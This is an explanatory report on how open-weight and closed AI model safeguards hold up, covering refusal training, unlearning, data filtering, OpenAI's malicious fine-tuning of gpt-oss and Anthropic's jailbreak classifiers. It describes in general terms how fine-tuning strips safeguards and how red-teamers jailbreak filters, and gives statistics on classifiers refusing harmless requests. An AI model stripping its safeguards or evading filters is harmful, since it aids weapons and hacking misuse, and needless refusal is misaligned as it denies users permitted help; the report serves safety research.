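Once a model's weights are public, the only safeguards that stay with every copy are those the developer trained into the model. Research since 2023 has shown that these safeguards are weak. People can cheaply undo refusal training in a downloaded model and, to a lesser degree, through fine-tuning APIs. Tse and colleagues point out that the risk remaining after a release therefore depends largely on how durable the built-in safeguards are. Researchers have spent several years looking for more durable ones.

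### Why refusal training leaves the knowledge in place

A model learns most of what it knows in pre-training. Refusal training uses far less data and rewards the model only for changing its answers. Suppose a model has read hundreds of papers on a dangerous virus, and its developer trains it to decline questions about making the virus spread more easily. Once the model declines reliably, further training has little to correct and hardly changes the weights. The model is never rewarded for forgetting the papers, and the developer may not want it to forget them, since a vaccine researcher could need the same facts.

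*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier study that described this kind of change as a "wrapper" on top of abilities the model still has. A little training on a related task can bring those abilities back.

The problem seems to get worse as models grow. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that larger models have a wider gap between the dangerous things they do with safeguards and those they can do without them.

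### Tamper-resistant training and unlearning

One response is to prepare the model for tampering while training it. In a typical version, the developer repeats a loop:

1. Make a temporary copy of the model and train the copy for a harmful purpose, as an attacker might.
2. Measure how much harmful ability the copy has gained.
3. Adjust the original so that the same attack would achieve less next time.
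4. Train the original on ordinary material as well, so that it stays useful.

This produces a model that resists the attacks used during training, but an attacker can try others. Casper and colleagues note that each of these methods trains against a narrow class of tampering, and they suggest using more varied attacks, training for longer, or starting during pre-training.

Unlearning aims to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. The developer collects some text for the model to forget and some for it to keep, then trains it to do badly on the first and as well as before on the second. One of the stronger methods, circuit breaking, works on the model's internal activity, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing a text. For text to keep, the training holds these numbers close to their original values. For text to forget, it pushes the new list, b, at right angles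 to the original list, a:

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ = 0

The two lists then have no direction in common, and the hope is that later layers can no longer read the harmful information.

But scrambling information does not necessarily erase it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, cite several studies in which further training on fewer than 100 examples reversed unlearning. Tse and colleagues mention a case where ten were enough. They conclude that these techniques hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it, a weakness much like that of refusal training.

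### What happened under stronger tests

Researchers who invent a defence often report that it withstood thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. Casper and colleagues reviewed tests by other researchers and found that the best defences, including those designed to resist tampering, lasted only several hundred training steps. Defences that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

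A method called TAR, presented in 2024, shows both problems. O'Brien and colleagues cite two later studies in which it withstood fine-tuning poorly, made the model's writing much less fluent and weakened unrelated abilities. They left it out of their own comparison because it was expensive to run and delicate.

Some of the disagreement between inventors and testers may come from their units. A step is one adjustment of the weights, which usually follows a small batch of examples:

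number of examples = number of steps × examples per step

Researchers measure attacks in examples, training steps, tokens, computing or human effort, and Casper and colleagues complain that this mix of measurements is difficult to compare or trust. For example, 300 steps at 16 examples per step use 4,800 examples, so researchers could truthfully report in one paper that a model withstood 4,000 examples and in another that it failed within 300 steps.

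A fair test of a safeguard requires independent testers to try many kinds of modification under many settings and report the most damaging result. Casper and colleagues found that a safeguard can look robust against one kind of tampering and fail against another, and that seemingly minor training settings can change the outcome. Nobody yet knows which attacks testers can safely leave out, and trying all of them would be impractical.

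The test should also include harmless fine-tuning, because businesses do this routinely. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, circuit breaking quickly stopped working after training on text unrelated to the blocked subject. Testers also need to check that a protected model is still useful, because a model that answers every question with gibberish would pass a test for harmful knowledge.

A model can score well on a test without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology that experts chose as a stand-in for knowledge relevant to weapons. Each question has four options, so random guessing should score 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers discarded every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model judges each answer without seeing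 the others.

Even a careful test reveals only what the testers managed to get out of the model. A more skilled attacker might get more.

### Deep Ignorance

Developers can filter the pre-training text so that the model never learns knowledge that would be difficult to remove later. O'Brien and colleagues, mainly from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford, tested how well this works for hazardous biology.

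They built a filter with two stages. First, a program searched each document for terms from a list that a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of the pre-training documents contained fewer than two of the terms and passed without further checks. A small classifier then checked whether the rest concerned the hazardous subject, since a harmless document, such as a hospital's advice page on flu, might also use several of the terms. Running the classifier took an estimated 0.83% of the computing needed to train the model.

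The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list had flagged, which was 8.4% of documents in the main part of pre-training and 9.4% in a final phase that used more specialised text. Using the classifier in the final phase reduced the share removed to about 5%, because it cleared nearly half of the flagged documents.

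O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability in the filtered models on tests of unrelated knowledge and common sense. The models did no better than chance on the version of the biology test that hides the other options.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed, using up to 305 million tokens of scientific text on the subject. The models resisted this training for 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with defences added after pre-training. Fine-tuning on harmless data did not bring out the knowledge either, presumably because the models had learned little of it.

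This is the best result so far for a built-in safeguard, but 10,000 steps is still little training. The 305 million tokens are about 1/1,800 of the models' pre-training data, and the attempt took around 17 hours on two data-centre processors. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can fine-tune a model could run the process for longer at little extra cost.

The researchers think good training material may be the main obstacle for attackers. WMDP's creators spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and its contents are fairly harmless. Assembling truly dangerous material would probably take more expertise, but nobody has established how much of that material an attacker would need. The 10,000-step figure also comes from the people who designed the filter, so it needs the same outside testing as other defences, which is possible because they published the models.

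The most important limit is that a user can still supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions that a language model wrote from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely stopped it from using the abstract, so the two defences complement each other. But no combination they tried worked when they both trained the model further and supplied the abstract.

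How much this matters depends on how much help the model adds. O'Brien and colleagues expect the extra help to be limited when the information is easy to search for, because someone who has found the right paper could read it themselves. But human experts are better than novices at finding answers in their own field, and Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of models. If so, a model ignorant of a subject would also be worse at researching it. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

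O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on false information about hazardous biology, expecting this to be a stronger safeguard than filtering alone. Instead, it often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to pick out plausible answers.

| Approach | When the developer applies it | What happens to the knowledge | Harmful training withstood | Other main weakness |
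| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal training | After pre-training | It stays, and the model declines to share it | Very little | Can wear away by accident |
| Tamper-resistant training | Usually after pre-training | It stays but should be harder to use | At best several hundred steps in outside tests | Often damages general ability |
| Unlearning | After pre-training | Mostly hidden | At best several hundred steps in outside tests, sometimes fewer than 100 examples | Harmless fine-tuning can reverse it |
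| Filtering | Before and during pre-training | The model mostly never learns it | 10,000 steps in the designers' own tests | Users can supply the knowledge in the prompt |

It is also unclear whether the result in *Deep Ignorance* carries over to leading models. The models it tested were small, were not trained as chatbots and were weaker than other open-weight models of their size. Larger models can learn more from fewer examples, so they might need a stricter filter, and developers may only discover a mistake in the filter at the end of an expensive training run.

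### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the problem of hacking

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot tried removing data from the training of a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which builds on Kimi K3, a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Reuters report, Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training text and from the simulated tasks the model practises on, while trying to preserve its general programming skill.

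*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another Chinese open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

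The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model was still far better at hacking than K3. Its score was 47.7 percentage points higher than K3's and would have been 57.2 points higher without the removal, so Moonshot prevented about a sixth of the increase.

Moonshot said it aimed to avoid publishing weights that would extend the absolute limit of cyber ability. By its own measurements it succeeded, because DeepSeek's model was already stronger. Critics of marginal risk object to this kind of comparison because the baseline moves as stronger models are released.

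The removal also came late in the model's development. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3, so its weights initially contained whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pre-training. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, trained their models from scratch. K3.1 Pro's weaker hacking skills may therefore be easier to restore, and the 81% score applies only to the model as Moonshot released it, not to a copy that someone has trained further. Refusals are unlikely to compensate for this. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that government testers found K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

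Filtering may suit biology better because dangerous biological knowledge is mostly precise facts that appear in a small fraction of documents. A developer can leave out most of those documents without making the model noticeably worse at writing emails or programs.

Hacking depends more on skills that developers want their models to have. To repair a flaw, a programmer has to read unfamiliar code, find the mistake and often show that someone could exploit it, and an attacker does the same. If a developer removes only texts about attacks from the training data, the model can still work out many attacks from its knowledge of programming. If the developer removes much more, the model loses the coding ability that customers pay for, a conflict that Bengio, Clare and colleagues also describe. Memorised facts also matter less because an attacker can often give the model the target's code.

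K3.1 Pro fits this explanation, since its hacking score more than doubled while Moonshot was improving its programming and withholding cyberattack material. But it is only one model, and Moonshot has not shown how thoroughly it removed this material. Moonshot argues that open weights help defenders by letting more organisations check their own software for flaws, but a model that is worse at exploiting flaws is probably also worse at finding them.

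Biology is not always easy to filter either. Casper and colleagues cite work in which filtering narrower scientific topics did not provide lasting protection, and an ineffective attempt at filtering for OpenAI's gpt-oss. They cannot say exactly why the results differ, partly because developers seldom disclose how much text they removed.

Filtering training data seems to do little for general behaviour such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. Models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick than ordinary ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model doesn't need rare facts to be abusive, and may need to have seen abuse to avoid it. A developer who filters out hazardous biology therefore still needs refusal training for other requests.

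### What the 2026 papers recommend

Three publications from 2026 treat data filtering as one of the most promising built-in safeguards for open-weight models. Casper and colleagues' list of 16 open problems appeared in a journal in March. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a set of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, followed in July and describes filtering as the hardest of these safeguards to remove after release. Tse and colleagues' framework, published in November, recommends that developers plan filtering before training begins and combine it with other defences, since it cannot stop people from supplying information later.

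Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues also call for worst-case testing before release, which they say is still uncommon. Tse and colleagues consider it necessary and would give auditors full access to the weights. They also want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any important change to the training data, the model's tools or the form of release.

Because safeguards are fragile, Tse and colleagues recommend a lower danger threshold for open-weight models than for closed ones. An ability that a company could safely offer through an API, with filters and account checks, might be too dangerous to release in an open-weight model. They add that estimates of the remaining risk are less certain for open-weight models and that developers should report this uncertainty.

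Some proposals would change what a developer releases. Tse and colleagues describe early work on training selected abilities into separate modules, which the developer could leave out of the published model. Mixtral's experts did not divide up by subject on their own, so a developer would have to build in this separation from the start, and researchers have so far shown it only at small scale. Casper and colleagues discuss keeping part of a model on the developer's server during a staged release while users run the rest. This slows the model, and users may be able to reconstruct the missing part.

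Other measures apply after release. Developers can put identifying marks in the weights to help investigators trace a harmful variant to its source, although further modification can remove them. Tse and colleagues want the platforms that distribute models to carry out identity checks and monitoring. The Singapore group also wants more research on how society can withstand misuse, because it does not think prevention alone is enough once weights are public.

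Developers have been slow to report work of this kind. Casper and colleagues examined the documents for ten of the most downloaded open-weight language models of 2025, each from a different organisation. Six developers mentioned filtering or otherwise selecting data for safety, most in a paragraph or less. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported tests of deliberate tampering. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or ways to trace copies.

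A developer may use a safeguard without mentioning it, but Casper and colleagues think companies have little incentive to invest in this research, because it is costly and no technical safeguard will withstand unlimited tampering. Z.AI, which co-wrote the November framework with Concordia AI, was among the ten developers, and its documents for GLM-4.5 mentioned none of these safeguards.

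## 2025: DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss

OpenAI ran its tests of deliberate tampering in the summer of 2025, before it published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. By then the Chinese company DeepSeek had published R1, a model close to the best closed ones, which raised the baseline for every later release. Meta, the best-known American publisher of weights, was starting to doubt that it should publish its strongest models.

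### DeepSeek-R1

A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers, which helps most in mathematics, programming and science. OpenAI introduced the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024, but kept its weights private and showed users only a summary of the steps. On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 under the permissive MIT licence and let users read the steps in full.

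By DeepSeek's own measurements, R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, compared with 79.2% for o1. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, it scored 71.5%, slightly behind o1's 75.7%. OpenAI had released the full version of o1 less than seven weeks before R1 came out.

DeepSeek also explained how it had trained R1. It started from V3, a model it had already published, and rewarded correct answers to problems that a computer could check. In a preliminary experiment without worked examples of reasoning, this raised the model's AIME score from 15.6% to 71%. DeepSeek then distilled R1 into six smaller models built on Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, the smallest with 1.5 billion parameters.

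R1 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. The estimate of training compute counts only the active parameters, so training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴, operations. That is less than a tenth of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

R1's safeguards were weak even before anyone modified it. Researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried to trick it into answering 50 harmful requests and succeeded every time. Yet any developer that compared its next model with existing open ones would now include R1 in the comparison, so the same release would look like a much smaller step in February 2025 than in December 2024.

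According to the guest commentary in AI Frontiers, R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 revived American companies' interest in open models. R1 also alarmed legislators. Within two weeks of its release, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Reddit that he thought the company had been on the wrong side of history about openness. He announced an open-weight model in March, then postponed it in July to run more safety tests.

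### Llama 4

Meta released two Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025, both mixtures of experts with 17 billion active parameters. Scout has 109 billion parameters in total and Maverick has 400 billion. Meta was still training a third model, Behemoth, with nearly 2 trillion parameters, and said Behemoth already beat GPT-4.5 on several science and mathematics tests.

Meta advertised a score of 1,417 for Maverick on Chatbot Arena, which put it in second place. Meta disclosed in the small print that the score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation. It had not published that version's weights. Chatbot Arena's operators said Meta should have made this clearer, and they changed their rules. When they tested the version people could download, it came 32nd. Meta denied a separate rumour that it had trained the models on test questions, and blamed some users' poor results on hosting companies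 that had not yet set the models up properly.

Meta then delayed Behemoth. In July, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people, would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about what it published. A year earlier he had argued that publishing weights made AI safer.

Safety may not have been the only reason. Llama 4 had disappointed many developers, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's engineers were struggling to improve Behemoth enough to justify releasing it. A company in that position has less to gain from giving away its next model. AI Frontiers describes Meta and OpenAI as converging on an unspoken policy of publishing weaker models and keeping the best ones closed. Meta followed this policy with its Muse models in 2026.

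### What OpenAI published

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, with a short usage policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) gives several reasons for the release, including lowering costs for small organisations and poorer countries, supporting research, and encouraging people to build on American models. The company still recommended its API to customers who wanted images, built-in tools or a fully managed service.

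| | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | DeepSeek-R1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All parameters | 20.9 billion | 116.8 billion | 671 billion |
| Active per token | 3.6 billion | 5.1 billion | 37 billion |
| Experts chosen per layer | 4 of 32 | 4 of 128 | 8 of 256, plus one always on |
| Size of the weights | 14 GB | 65 GB | About 671 GB at one byte |

The gpt-oss files are small because OpenAI stored the experts at 4.25 bits per parameter. In the larger model, the experts hold 114.7 billion parameters, which take up 61 GB, and the remaining 2.1 billion add about 4 GB at two bytes each. The larger model therefore fits on one 80 GB data-centre processor, and the smaller one runs on a computer with 16 GB of memory.

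According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model scored 90% on MMLU and 80.1% on GPQA, close to the scores of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller closed reasoning models. It was less reliable on facts, and without web access it answered questions about people incorrectly 49% of the time, compared with 36% for o4-mini. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* argued that the model matched o4-mini on the usual tests but was far weaker at almost everything else. If so, its benchmark scores may also overstate how useful it would be to an attacker.

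The released model avoided disallowed answers in 97.9% to 99.3% of cases, depending on the subject, when tested with known tricks for getting around refusals. This was about the same as o4-mini.

### Testing the model after an attack

Developers of earlier open-weight models, including Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, had reported refusal rates like these as evidence of safety. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and their OpenAI colleagues objected that such tests cover only the released version, which a determined attacker would retrain. They therefore retrained gpt-oss-120b themselves, which they call malicious fine-tuning, and measured the result.

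The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing, which cut its refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly zero while preserving its general abilities. They then made one version as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking. They left out AI self-improvement, the third danger OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far from the threshold and that a little more training would not change that.

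OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, defines "High" capability in biology as the ability to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3, its strongest reasoning model that spring, to be below High in both biology and hacking, so Wallace and colleagues used it as the closed model for comparison. In biology, they used a version of o3 that didn't refuse, to represent what someone might get by tricking the public version. The open models for comparison were Kimi K2, Qwen3 Thinking and R1-0528, an updated R1.

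### The results in biology

The biology version could browse the web and had extra training on specialist material. The researchers gave it four tests. Most of the experts' scores come from OpenAI's model card.

| Test | What it measures | Experts' score | Modified gpt-oss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of a biological attack | About 20% | Above the experts, level with the open models |
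| Tacit Knowledge | Know-how that people rarely write down | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two, level with o3 and Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding mistakes in published laboratory procedures | 42% for the median expert | Below the experts and o3, slightly above R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding mistakes in unpublished procedures | 36.4% for a strong expert | Below the experts and o3, above all three open models |

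The released gpt-oss scored zero on Gryphon Free Response because it refused to answer. A developer that tested only this version could have concluded that the model contained no useful knowledge about biological attacks, even though the modified version did better than the experts.

Wallace and colleagues report that the modified model beat o3 by one point on Tacit Knowledge and trailed it on the other three tests. But o3 ranks first on Tacit Knowledge in the model card, so the one-point lead is best treated as a tie.

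SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the modified model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than R1-0528 with web browsing. In a wider assessment that included manual tests, SecureBio found the modified model less reliable and less thorough than o3.

Most of these tests use harmless questions in place of dangerous ones and, like Meta's uplift study of Llama 3, measure written answers rather than laboratory work.

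### The results in hacking

To improve the model's hacking, the researchers trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, competition puzzles in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. They kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test and blocked websites with solutions. The modified model scored 3 percentage points below o3 on the professional puzzles, and its improvement over the released version was within the margin of error.

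The researchers also built five simulated networks in which a model had to carry out a whole attack. No model, including o3, completed any of them unaided.

Wallace and colleagues attribute the small gain partly to the original model never refusing these tasks, so removing refusals had no effect. Web access didn't help much either. The model left the browser unused in 74% of attempts and found something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as giving up too early or wasting time on slow commands, and the model had already received a lot of training meant to correct those.

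An attacker can also simply try again. The researchers counted a puzzle as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded, and used this formula to estimate what more attempts would achieve:

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success in one attempt, and α is 1 if attempts are independent and smaller if a model that fails once tends to fail the same way again. If p were 5%, for example, at least one of 12 independent attempts would succeed 46% of the time, but with α at 0.5 the figure drops to 16%. Fitting the formula to gpt-oss's results, the researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching public code for flaws on their own computer could make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live network would probably set off an alarm long before the 367th.

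Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss added at most a little to the biological abilities of open models, and that the extra risk was small. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group agreed that the modified model had not reached the High capability level.

### What the outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked the computer scientist Daniel Kang, SecureBio and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to criticise the method before the release. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent.

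The changes improved the experiment. OpenAI gave the model more practice at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, where it was weakest. It created TroubleshootingBench from procedures that experts had used themselves and that were not online. It also updated an old virology test and separated failures caused by refusal from those caused by lack of ability. OpenAI declined to let the model choose among several attempts in every test because it expected little benefit, and it refused to drop ProtocolQA, which one recommendation criticised as an incomplete measure of real laboratory work.

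METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations. OpenAI counts nine of them as adopted, while METR counts eight. METR's review was narrow because OpenAI considered only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days and did not ask METR whether publishing the weights was a good idea. A nondisclosure agreement required METR to show OpenAI its account before publication. METR removed one reference to a confidential draft at OpenAI's request but said its conclusions had not changed.

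METR's main remaining objection was about the threshold for rating a model High. It had asked OpenAI to say clearly what result would meet that threshold. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not disclose them or its reasons for them. METR noted that o3 already scored above the experts on three of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. A model that scored below o3 could therefore still be close to High, and outsiders cannot tell how large the gap was.

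Other reactions to the process were mostly favourable. The blogger thezvi collected several in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, praised the company for fine-tuning the model and for saying which advice it had rejected. The researcher David Manheim thought OpenAI had acted about as responsibly as possible, but called that a very low bar. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thought there was about a 25% chance that the model would in hindsight count as High, but expected the release to do more good than harm.

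thezvi himself thought the release was a huge mistake, mainly because competitors could use the model's visible reasoning to train their own. The tests did not address this risk.

### How long the result stays valid

OpenAI has better training methods than almost any criminal group, so most attackers in August 2025 would probably have done worse than its researchers. This makes the study much stronger evidence than a refusal rate. But it doesn't give an upper limit on what people can do with gpt-oss, and OpenAI calls the hacking scores likely lower bounds in the model card.

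Wallace and colleagues list several reasons they may have underestimated the model. Their training sets were fairly small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model simple tools, although other researchers had got better results by dividing work among several copies of a model. They also did not put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pre-training.

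The researchers have some indirect evidence that restoring this text would achieve little. OpenAI had roughly halved the text from several biology datasets, but gpt-oss still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which was trained without such a reduction. This suggests that the reduction barely weakened the model and was therefore a poor safeguard. The researchers did not directly test the effect of restoring the text.

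A budget in the millions is also large compared with what the model cost to train. OpenAI used 2.1 million processor-hours for gpt-oss-120b, which thezvi prices at $4.2 million to $8.4 million. At the same rates, $1 million would buy between an eighth and a quarter of that computing time. A company might spend more than the imagined attacker for innocent reasons. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the result for others to build on. OpenAI's study did not cover this case.

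The gpt-oss weights will remain available in later years, when attackers will also have better tools and stronger models to learn from. But attackers may not bother to improve an old model when they can download a better one, so the larger danger probably comes from the whole series of releases.

### A baseline that rose during the study

OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out in July 2025, too late for SecureBio's assessment, but OpenAI added them to its own tests and cited them as evidence that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do. If OpenAI had finished a month earlier, gpt-oss would have looked like a bigger advance, because its modified version generally did better than R1-0528.

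The comparison was also uneven because the researchers gave gpt-oss extra training and web access but did not modify the other open models. This probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead, which makes their conclusion more cautious. But even the released gpt-oss clearly beat all three rivals on TroubleshootingBench, the test that models were least likely to have seen in training.

Test scores also leave out cost. thezvi pointed out that gpt-oss is much cheaper and faster to run than Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. He shared the worry that small advances add up, but considered OpenAI's rule reasonable if both of its conditions were binding: the modified model must stay below High, and it must not make things substantially worse. OpenAI did not say how large an advance would have stopped the release.

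Wallace and colleagues saw this danger too and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well. The value of that advice depends on the absolute threshold, and outsiders could not examine OpenAI's.

### Could a leading model pass?

The argument for releasing gpt-oss relied on a stronger closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below the High threshold. A developer that wants to publish its best model has no stronger model to compare it with, so it would have to show directly that the modified version stays below the threshold. It would also fail the test of not advancing open models, unless a competitor had already published one as good.

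By August 2025 OpenAI's best products were past this point in biology. The company had treated ChatGPT Agent, released in July, as High and kept it behind provider-side safeguards. Anthropic had been in a similar position since May with Claude Opus 4. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (Greenblatt, 2025) reports that Anthropic could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. Under OpenAI's two conditions, neither model's weights would have been suitable for publication.

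The method therefore supports publishing models that trail the best closed ones. OpenAI released GPT-5 only two days after gpt-oss, according to AI Frontiers. Other developers have not agreed to the same conditions, and Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to publish an advanced model's weights.

Trailing the best models also gives open models only temporary protection from reaching High, because High is a fixed level of danger and open models keep improving. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might reach it if progress continued at the same pace. They thought developers would then need new ways to prevent harmful fine-tuning, and society would need better defences against biological attacks and cyberattacks.

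## 2025 and 2026: what the provider of a closed model can see and stop

By mid-2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were selling models that would not have met OpenAI's conditions for publishing the weights of gpt-oss. To limit misuse of such models, the companies rely heavily on safeguards they run themselves, which have had to keep up with stronger models released in quick succession.

| Developer | From mid-2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
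| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, o1 | o3, GPT-5 | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4, Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5, Gemini 3 | Gemini 4 |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November 2026, and Google released several versions of Gemini 4 that autumn. Anthropic also still offers its Mythos line, now at version 5.2, to organisations it has vetted.

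### Filters on requests and answers

A jailbreak is a way of phrasing requests that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work for most questions on a subject, because someone building a biological weapon would need help with many steps over a long period. Its main defence is a set of classifiers that filter both requests and answers.

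Anthropic starts with written rules, for example that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making chemical weapons. It uses the rules to generate sample requests and answers, and fine-tunes language models as classifiers to tell the harmful ones from the harmless ones. In automated tests, the first version of these classifiers cut the share of jailbreaks that worked from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic also offered rewards for breaking the system, and participants found one universal jailbreak.

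According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025), this protection added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a cheaper design. The first check is a linear probe, which uses numbers the model has already computed while processing the text. It multiplies each number, a, by a learned weight, w, and adds the results to a constant, b:

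suspicion score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

If the score is high, the system sends the exchange to a stronger classifier that checks the request and the answer together. This helps when an answer looks harmless without the request. The system can tolerate fairly frequent errors from the probe because the probe only passes exchanges on and doesn't refuse them.

average extra computing = cost of first check + share passed on × cost of second check

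Suppose the probe adds 0.1% to the computation needed for an exchange and passes 2% of exchanges to a classifier that adds 45%. The average increase is then 0.1% + 0.02 × 45%, or 1%. These inputs are invented, but Anthropic reports an increase of roughly 1% for its real system. In a month of use with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05% of harmless requests.

In more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious weakness in the new system but no universal jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) counts only attempts by people who triggered the classifiers more than 5% of the time, so that casual users don't make the system look safer. Some attacks that disguised the request or the answer also lowered the model's score on GPQA, the science test, from 74% to as low as 32%. The loss varied, and Anthropic expects attackers to find methods that preserve more of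 the model's ability.

These figures come from Anthropic's own tests and cover a narrow range of weapons-related information. Requests for hacking help are harder to filter, because a security engineer and a criminal may ask for the same thing.

### Accounts, bans and vetted customers

A provider can also look at a customer's behaviour over time. Anthropic runs slower and more accurate checks on stored conversations. These can reveal jailbreaks that the live classifiers missed, but they cannot stop an answer already sent. OpenAI makes GPT-6 Astra refuse a wider range of hacking requests from accounts it considers high-risk, and examines more of their earlier activity.

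Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) reports these figures on bans for July to December 2025:

| | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 3.6% of bans |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 3.3% of appeals, 0.12% of bans |

Most people who were banned never appealed, so the small number of reversals does not mean that nearly all the bans were right. The total also includes accounts banned for using Claude from countries Anthropic does not serve, and it does not include the dangerous users Anthropic missed.

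Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds used Claude to prepare attacks, for instance by writing malicious software, and 6.5% used it to move through a network they had already entered. Anthropic scored 33% of the users as medium risk or higher in the first half of the period and 56% in the second. The sample covers only people Anthropic caught and knew enough about to assess, so part of the increase could reflect better detection.

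The study also suggests that reviewers can no longer judge attackers' skill by the number of techniques they use. The least skilled attackers used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20, since the model can supply techniques its user has never learned.

Bans work better if people cannot easily open another account. In 2025, OpenAI began requiring a government-issued identity document from organisations that wanted API access to some of its advanced models. This makes it harder to return after a ban, but someone with a valid document may still intend harm, and criminals can use other people's documents.

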